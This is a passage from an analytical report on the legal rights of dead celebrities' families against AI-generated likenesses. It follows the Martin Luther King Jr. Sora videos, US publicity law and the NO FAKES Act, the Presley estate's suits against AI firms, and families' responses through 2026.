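Even a valid claim can fail under the First Amendment. California's courts use a test from *Comedy III Productions v. Gary Saderup* (2001), which also concerned dead celebrities. An artist had sold T-shirts printed with his charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges, and the owner of the comedians' rights sued. The California Supreme Court held that free speech protects a work that adds significant creative elements to turn a likeness into something new, but not a literal depiction whose value comes mainly from the celebrity's fame. The artist lost because the court found his drawing skilful but literal.

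The test gives awkward results for Sora because it makes the invented scenes, which the families objected to most, easier to defend than realistic ones. A federal appeals court ruled against the maker of a football video game because it had realistically recreated a college player doing what had made him famous. On that reasoning, a respectful clip of King speaking at a lectern is the hardest to defend, while a clip of him wrestling Malcolm X is easier because nothing like it ever happened. A court could avoid this result by holding that a photorealistic face is a literal copy whatever the person is shown doing, or that a user who types one sentence has contributed too little to transform the likeness. A Georgia court would also be free to use a different test.

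### One clip, three possible defendants

One clip still circulating after the pause showed King stealing from a grocery store. Suppose a user in Ohio made it from a text prompt in early October 2025, posted it on TikTok as a joke and earned nothing.

King, Inc. would want Georgia's law to apply, and a court in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, might well agree. In *Cairns v. Franklin Mint* (2002), a dispute over merchandise showing Diana, Princess of Wales, the federal appeals court for California applied the law of Britain, where Diana had lived. Britain recognised no right over a person's likeness after death, so her estate lost the claim. By the same reasoning, King's heirs have only the rights Georgia grants, and probably cannot use California's replica law with its $10,000 minimum. Some families from outside Georgia might also be able to use its law. A federal judge in Georgia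 suggested in 2012 that the state's right could cover people who had lived elsewhere, though only in an unpublished opinion, as Rothman's Roadmap to the Right of Publicity notes.

The moral case is strongest against the user, but that claim would be the hardest to win in court. Georgia law requires financial gain, and the user had none. The user could also defend the clip as a joke about a public figure, and probably has too little money to make a lawsuit worthwhile. The legal claim might be stronger if the clip had appeared on an account that earned advertising revenue.

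OpenAI is a more promising target than the user because it ran Sora as a business. King, Inc. could argue that famous faces drew people to the app, so OpenAI gained from King's likeness whether or not the user did. OpenAI would reply that it offered a general video generator, that the user chose King, and that it never advertised Sora with his face. Unlike Bolen's product, which was solely a likeness of King, Sora could generate videos of almost anything.

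An older Georgia case, which the judges discussed in 1982, gives some guidance on who is liable. A nightclub had used a dancer's photograph in a magazine advertisement without permission, and the court made the club pay but not the magazine. TikTok resembles the magazine, since it only carried videos that others had made. OpenAI's role was larger, because its model produced the videos and its staff had decided to let users generate "historical figures". That decision would make it hard for OpenAI to blame the user alone.

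OpenAI could also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 law that shields online services from liability for content that other people provide. The law does not protect a company from liability for content it helped to create, and being responsible "in part" for the creation is enough. OpenAI would say that the user provided the content by writing the prompt. King, Inc. would answer that the user wrote only a sentence, from which OpenAI's model generated King's face, his voice and every frame of the shop. King, Inc. seems to have the better argument, but the question remains unsettled.

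TikTok has a much stronger claim to immunity under Section 230. Its remaining risk is the law's exception for intellectual property, because courts disagree about whether that exception includes state rights of publicity. The federal appeals court for California has limited it to federal rights, while the one covering Pennsylvania has held that state rights count. The outcome of a suit by King, Inc. could therefore depend on where it sued.

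On these facts, King, Inc. would probably lose against the user and TikTok, and would have an arguable but expensive case against OpenAI. If the clip reproduced the "I Have a Dream" speech, the estate could also sue for copyright infringement, because it claims copyright in King's words. Section 230 does not bar copyright claims. A trial court held that the speech had entered the public domain, but in 1999 an appeals court revived the estate's copyright claim against the broadcaster CBS.

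Bernice King is therefore right about ownership, but her claim goes too far if it means that nobody may use the image without asking. "Public domain" is a copyright term, and copyright does not protect a face. But Georgia gave King's heirs a property right in his likeness, so anyone selling busts of him or advertising with his picture needs their permission. That right does not clearly cover a stranger who makes a free video, however cruel. OpenAI's pause covered every depiction of King in Sora, including many that King, Inc. could not have stopped in court.

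### The NO FAKES Act

A federal law could replace much of this patchwork with one rule. Members of Congress from both parties introduced the latest version of the NO FAKES Act, which OpenAI supports, on 20 May 2026. It was the bill's fourth appearance in about three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June, as its sponsors announced in Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026).

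The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), in the version that the committee sent to the full chamber, would give everyone a right to authorise digital replicas of themselves. Heirs would hold the right for ten years after a death and could then renew it for five years at a time, for up to 70 years in total. For King, that limit would fall in April 2038. To renew, heirs would have to show that they had recently allowed some public use of the person's voice or likeness, and a film or recording on sale would be enough.

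King, Inc. should easily meet that requirement. The committee added a special registration period for heirs of people who died long ago, but it would end 90 days after the law took effect. A family that kept a relative's image off the market, out of grief or principle, would lose the right after ten years. That is hard to reconcile with the Georgia Supreme Court's 1982 reasoning that someone who avoided exploiting their image deserved at least as much protection as someone who exploited it.

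The bill would improve King, Inc.'s position against the Ohio user, because it covers any public display of an unauthorised replica, whether or not anyone profits. The user could still rely on its exceptions for satire, commentary and historical portrayals. Under the bill as introduced in May, an individual would owe at least $5,000 in damages per work, and labelling the replica as AI-generated would not be a defence.

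The bill would do less against a company like OpenAI. The maker of a tool would be liable only if it had designed or marketed the tool mainly to copy specific people without permission, or if the tool had little other commercial use. A general video generator would almost certainly meet neither condition. After receiving a valid notice about a video in a public feed, the company would have to remove it and, on some services, later uploads of the same file. The estate would still have to find and report each new video. OpenAI stopped all new videos of King on 16 October 2025, which in this respect gave King, Inc. more than the bill would have.

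The bill would also override future state laws on replicas (Holland & Knight, 2026). The May version exempted state laws that existed on 2 January 2025, one day after California's replica rule took effect. New York's amendment came eleven months after that date, too late for the exemption.

Opponents think the bill would lead services to remove too much lawful speech. Trendacosta (2026), writing in *Tell Congress* for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, called it "another layer of internet censorship" that misses the real privacy harms. A service that faces damages for leaving a video up, and little risk for taking it down, has a reason to remove doubtful cases, including satire. To counter this, the bill sets penalties of $25,000 or more for false notices, but a satirist would have to sue to collect.

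Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked the bill on the floor on 30 September 2026, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Heirs still had to rely on state law when the Presley estate went to court that autumn.

### The Presley estate's suit against Suno

On 6 November 2026 the companies that control Elvis Presley's music, name and image sued Suno, which makes an AI music generator. They had sued Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, about two weeks earlier, as Schwarzkopp (2026) reported in *Elvis-Verwalter verklagen nun auch Suno*. The Suno suit includes copyright claims and a claim under Tennessee's ELVIS Act, a 2024 law that protects performers' voices and likenesses from unauthorised imitation, including by AI. Presley lived in Tennessee, but the companies sued in federal court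 in California.

*Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator* (Henderson, 2026) reports that they submitted nearly 50 recorded examples. They want damages, an order to stop further infringement, and the destruction of unauthorised copies, including those in Suno's datasets. Suno responded that it does not allow prompts naming specific artists or songs, and that it screens uploaded audio and lyrics. OpenAI, by contrast, had chosen to let users ask for King by name before the pause.

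Estates had already begun to use the Tennessee law in more traditional disputes. In November 2025, Johnny Cash's estate sued Coca-Cola over an advertisement in which a human tribute singer allegedly copied Cash's voice, according to Bloomberg Law's *Johnny Cash's Estate Sues Coke Over Ad Seeming to Use His Voice* (2025). An advertisement is plainly commercial, and the advertiser chose the imitation. Presley's representatives have a harder case because Suno's customers choose what to generate, much as Sora's users did.

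A group of living musicians made related arguments when they sued Suno in 2026 under the publicity laws of many states, including Georgia. According to Complete Music Update (2026), they allege that the company trained its model to connect musicians' names with their vocal characteristics. If a court accepts that theory, the violation would begin in training, before any user types a prompt, and a company could no longer argue that the customer alone chose the likeness.

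David Greene, a former NPR host, sued Google over an AI voice that allegedly imitated his. A federal judge held that copyright law did not displace the claim, because Greene objected to the product's output and nobody can copyright a voice, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Greene v. Google LLC* (2026). The ruling removed one possible obstacle for now, but the judge sent the case back to a California state court without deciding whether Google had copied Greene's voice. An estate could use the same argument for a dead person's voice if state law lets the right survive death.

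## After the pause, October 2025 to December 2026

On 20 October 2025, four days after the King pause, OpenAI made a public promise to living performers about their likenesses. It did so in a joint statement with the actor Bryan Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, two large talent agencies and the agencies' trade association. The promise did not mention people who had died, and it was firmer than the one OpenAI had made to estates.

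### The agreement with Hollywood

The talent agencies had started to object soon after the launch. Lee's *WME opts clients out of AI video tool* (2025) reported that WME told OpenAI it was opting all of its clients out of the new Sora. Creative Artists Agency wrote that Sora exposed its clients and their intellectual property to "significant risk", according to TheWrap's *CAA Takes Hard Line Against OpenAI's Sora*. Michigan Public's *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent* quoted a statement from United Talent Agency that called the use of clients' work and likenesses without consent, credit or pay "exploitation, not innovation". In the same report, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's national executive director, argued that rights holders could not feasibly find every use of their material. Kelly Carlin had made much the same complaint about videos of her father.

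Sora already required consent from WME's living clients, so the agency's notice should have been unnecessary for them. But Cranston, who played Walter White in *Breaking Bad*, told SAG-AFTRA that Sora users had generated his voice and likeness without his permission. The safety system had failed to enforce OpenAI's rule, which suggests that WME was right to send the notice.

The full statement appears in Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025), a copy of the union's press release. OpenAI "expressed regret for these unintentional generations" and said it had strengthened its guardrails for people who do not opt in. It did not explain how the videos of Cranston had got through or what it had changed. It promised all "artists, performers, and individuals" the right to decide whether and how Sora could simulate them, and said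 it would respond "expeditiously" to complaints. All the signatories endorsed the NO FAKES Act.

Most of this restated the cameo rule OpenAI announced at launch. The new parts were the admission that the rule had failed, the repairs, and the commitment on complaints, which had no deadline. Sean Astin, the union's president, welcomed the agreement but said the policy "must be durable" and that he wanted the protections in law. He had good reason to want this, since OpenAI had changed its rules on likeness several times in seven months.

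It makes little sense to read "individuals" as including the dead, because a dead person cannot opt in and OpenAI had told estates only four days earlier that they would have to ask for removal. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* described an opt-in policy for living people and a separate policy of requests from estates for the dead. Astin called opt-in "the only way to do business", but under OpenAI's rules it stopped applying when a performer died. OpenAI treated the Cranston videos as a malfunction, whereas the King videos had been possible because it had decided to allow historical figures.

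Some coverage made the October agreements sound broader than they were. Michigan Public reported that OpenAI had agreed to "take down" the fake videos of King, but in the joint statement with King, Inc., OpenAI had agreed only to stop making new ones.

J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer-advocacy nonprofit, objected that both agreements had followed complaints from well-connected people. "That's all well and good if you're famous," Branch said, as quoted by Fortune (2025). The criticism fairly describes how OpenAI came to act. But the 20 October promise, as written, covered every living person, so an unknown person whose likeness appeared in Sora could cite it as easily as Cranston could. OpenAI's offer to estates was narrower and applied only to public figures.

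### How the opt-out worked in practice

The clearest evidence that estates could use the opt-out comes from the London law firm Mishcon de Reya. On 30 October 2025, two weeks after the King announcement, it wrote that it had stopped the unauthorised use of the likenesses of several "high-profile deceased persons" on behalf of their families. The firm did not name the families, describe what proof OpenAI had asked for, or say how long each request took. It was also advertising its reputation-protection service, so it had a reason to stress its successes. But the same article called the opt-out "deeply flawed" because of the burden on grieving relatives, which suggests the firm was not writing only to flatter the process.

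OpenAI's voluntary offer gave British families a remedy that a British court probably would not, because the dead generally have no continuing legal rights in the UK. Relatives might still have a copyright claim if someone had used a photograph or recording they owned to make the deepfake.

By December, OpenAI's statements no longer made clear which estates could opt out. An OpenAI spokesman told the news agency AFP that representatives of "recently deceased" figures could ask for their likenesses to be kept out of Sora, according to The Star's *AI resurrections of dead celebrities amuse and rankle*. OpenAI had used the "recently deceased" limit on 8 October and dropped it on 16 October. The spokesman may have reused the older statement, since the rest of his answer closely matched it. If he was describing the actual policy, OpenAI had quietly withdrawn its most important concession to families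 such as Malcolm X's.

AFP also described videos that were circulating at the time. In them, Queen Elizabeth II praised "delightfully orange" cheese puffs in a supermarket and leapt onto a wrestler, Saddam Hussein walked into a wrestling ring with a gun, and Pope John Paul II tried to skateboard. Other clips showed Winston Churchill, Elvis Presley and Michael Jackson, although IBTimes UK had found in early October that Sora refused requests for Jackson.

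Users could have made these clips weeks earlier and kept reposting them, so the clips do not prove that Sora would still have produced the same people in December. Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies faked images and co-founded the security company GetReal, gave more direct evidence. He told AFP that OpenAI had "(mostly) stopped" the creation of King videos but was not stopping users from taking the identities of "many other celebrities". He gave no figures, and his company has a commercial interest in the problem, but his description is consistent with the rules OpenAI had announced in October.

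Farid also expected that some other AI model would lack even the protection King had, so the problem would "only get worse". AFP's fact-checkers found AI-generated clips of the film director Rob Reiner spreading soon after his death in December 2025, but did not report which tool had produced them. Such clips are a problem for any opt-out for the dead, including one limited to recent deaths, because public interest in a celebrity is highest in the days after the death, when relatives are arranging a funeral and may not yet know who has authority over the estate.

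OpenAI's offer to estates did not cover people who had never been public figures. Constance de Saint Laurent, a professor at Maynooth University in Ireland, told AFP that it would be "traumatising" to start receiving videos of a dead family member. At launch, the app's block on uploaded photographs of faces gave private people some protection, but OpenAI later relaxed it.

### The safety page of March 2026

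OpenAI published *Creating with Sora safely*, an updated description of Sora's protections, on 23 March 2026, five months after it promised to strengthen guardrails for historical figures. The page does not describe those guardrails or mention historical figures, dead people or estates.

OpenAI wrote that it took "measures to block depictions of public figures", except for those who used the character feature, the new name for cameos. This does not show whether OpenAI had ended the exception for historical figures. The wording seems to rule out videos of any dead celebrity, who could not have recorded a character, but OpenAI had used almost the same words in its launch-day post, while the app was producing videos of King, Nixon and Robin Williams.

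According to the page, OpenAI had gone much further for living people. The owner of a character could now switch on stricter guardrails, which limited major changes to their appearance and kept Sora from putting them in embarrassing situations. Bernice King and Ilyasah Shabazz had objected to videos that put their fathers in such situations. OpenAI evidently thought it could build at least an imperfect filter for embarrassment, and it could have applied the same filter to every dead public figure by default. That would have allowed a classroom film of King at a lectern while blocking the clip of him robbing a grocery store. It would also have blocked much satire, which often works by embarrassing its target.

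The rule on photographs had moved in the other direction. Users could now turn pictures of family and friends into videos after attesting that everyone shown had consented. OpenAI applied stricter limits to these videos than to characters and always added a watermark when users shared them. It did not explain how the rule applied to people who had died. Taken literally, the rule would stop a widow from animating a photograph of her husband, because he could not consent. In practice users only had to tick a box, so the rule depended on their honesty. A stranger could falsely claim consent from a living or a dead person, though a living person could at least complain.

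The page offered tools to report any video for abuse, and OpenAI promised there to honour takedown requests from creators whose work a Sora video infringed. An heir who objected to a likeness could use the report button. The page gave no separate route for estates, although OpenAI had invited them to make requests in October. OpenAI may still have been accepting those requests, but a family that consulted its main safety page would not have learned of the option.

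### The end of Sora

On 24 March 2026, the day after publishing the page, OpenAI announced that it was discontinuing Sora. The app closed on 26 April. Developers, who could build the video model into their own products, lost access on 24 September.

OpenAI gave no specific reason in its shutdown notice. Press reports linked the decision to a shortage of computing capacity, cost pressure and a shift towards business products. Sora's audience had reportedly peaked at about a million users and then fallen below 500,000, while the service cost an estimated $1 million a day to run. If that estimate still held after the audience shrank, OpenAI was spending more than $2 a day on each user. None of the reported reasons involved King or the objections of other families, and the costs alone would explain the closure.

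The decision also ended a partnership with Disney, which had agreed in December 2025 to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and to license more than 200 of its characters for use in Sora over three years. OpenAI had announced no comparable licensing deal with the estates of real people.

After Sora closed, it no longer mattered when OpenAI would lift the King pause. In a joint statement quoted by Engadget, OpenAI and King, Inc. had said their work concerned how King's likeness appeared in "Sora generations". The offer to other estates likewise concerned "Sora cameos". Both commitments therefore covered a product that no longer exists. They may have influenced how OpenAI handles depictions of dead people elsewhere, but their wording required nothing outside Sora.

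OpenAI continued to generate pictures of people. MacRumors reported that it introduced ChatGPT Images 2.0, a new version of its image generator, in the same week that the Sora app closed. An estate that had opted someone out of Sora could not rely on the October statement to keep that person out of ChatGPT's images, and the March 2025 opt-out for those images had not mentioned heirs.

Users could also turn to other video generators. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, ranked several competitors above the most capable version of Sora 2, including Seedance 2.0 from the Chinese company ByteDance, Kling 3.0 and Runway 4.5. OpenAI's promises did not bind these companies, and Bernice King's acquaintance with Altman would have been little help with ByteDance. A family seeking the same protection everywhere would have had to approach each developer separately.

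### The families in 2026

Robin Williams's children, Zak, Zelda and Cody, took a different approach in August 2026 by reviving his Instagram account, whose last post was from July 2014, a few weeks before he died. In a joint message, they described it as a "safe, trusted place" for authentic photographs, videos and stories, in what would have been his 75th year.

On Monday 17 August, Zelda Williams wrote more bluntly that publishing genuine clips was "one of the best ways we've now found to fight back" against the "rampant AI abuse" of her father's voice and likeness on Instagram. Variety reported the remark, and ABC News' *Why Robin Williams' kids revived his Instagram account* (2026) quoted it. The family's legal position in California was stronger than most, but a lawsuit would have had to identify a defendant for each video. The account avoided that requirement and gave fans somewhere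 to check what was real. However, it could not remove any fakes, and it required the children to keep doing work that the people making the videos had created for them.

A month later, people were sharing a more deceptive fake, a supposedly "private video" in which Robin Williams talked about conspiracies. On 21 September Zelda Williams wrote on X that it was "clearly AI", with a "robotic and terrible" voice, according to Martinez in *Robin Williams' Daughter Zelda Calls Out Another AI Video of Actor*. She told whoever had made it to "let him rest" and objected to people using a dead man to make their arguments more convincing.

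The conspiracy video was meant to pass as a real recording, unlike most of the clips that relatives had complained about in October 2025, and some fans apparently believed it was real. A collection of authentic material is more useful against this kind of fake than against an obvious joke, because viewers can compare the voices.

Dolly Parton, the country singer, died on 25 August 2026 at 80. On 4 September her sister Stella Parton wrote on Instagram that people were posting a "tremendous amount" of AI material every day and that the family had found it hard to absorb or ignore (Patton, *Dolly Parton's Sister Says 'Fake AI Garbage' Has Been Challenging to Ignore*, 2026). She asked the public to show more compassion and did not single out any company or video.

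Novak (2026), in *Dolly Parton's Sister Asks People to Stop Posting AI Slop*, collected examples of AI-generated pictures and videos of Parton. Two days after her death, President Trump posted a picture of himself with her, although there seems to be no evidence that they ever met. One video showed her arriving in heaven to find Tupac Shakur, Michael Jackson and Marilyn Monroe. Another showed her singing with Elvis Presley and Whitney Houston, and commenters called it a "wonderful tribute".

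Those comments raise a problem that the King case had largely avoided. Few people would defend a video of King making monkey noises, but many people sharing AI videos of Parton were probably mourning her. A filter against hateful or degrading content would allow most of these clips because they aren't hostile. The family objected to the imitation itself, while they were grieving.

Parton had also stated her wishes clearly. In 2023 she told the British newspaper Metro, "I hope nobody can ever replicate me or what I do," and added that duplicating a human being "don't seem right to me". Families and companies usually have to guess what a dead person would have wanted, but a developer could have relied on Parton's statement and blocked her likeness without waiting for her estate to ask.

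Even OpenAI's narrowest rule, which covered only the "recently deceased", would have let Parton's estate make a request. But the Sora app had been closed for four months, and the pictures, songs and videos that Novak described could have been made with many different tools. Some people using her image were not paying tribute. The security company Allure Security found social media scams that used it in the days after her death, and Novak suggested that Parton's long record of charity work made her especially useful to fraudsters asking for donations.
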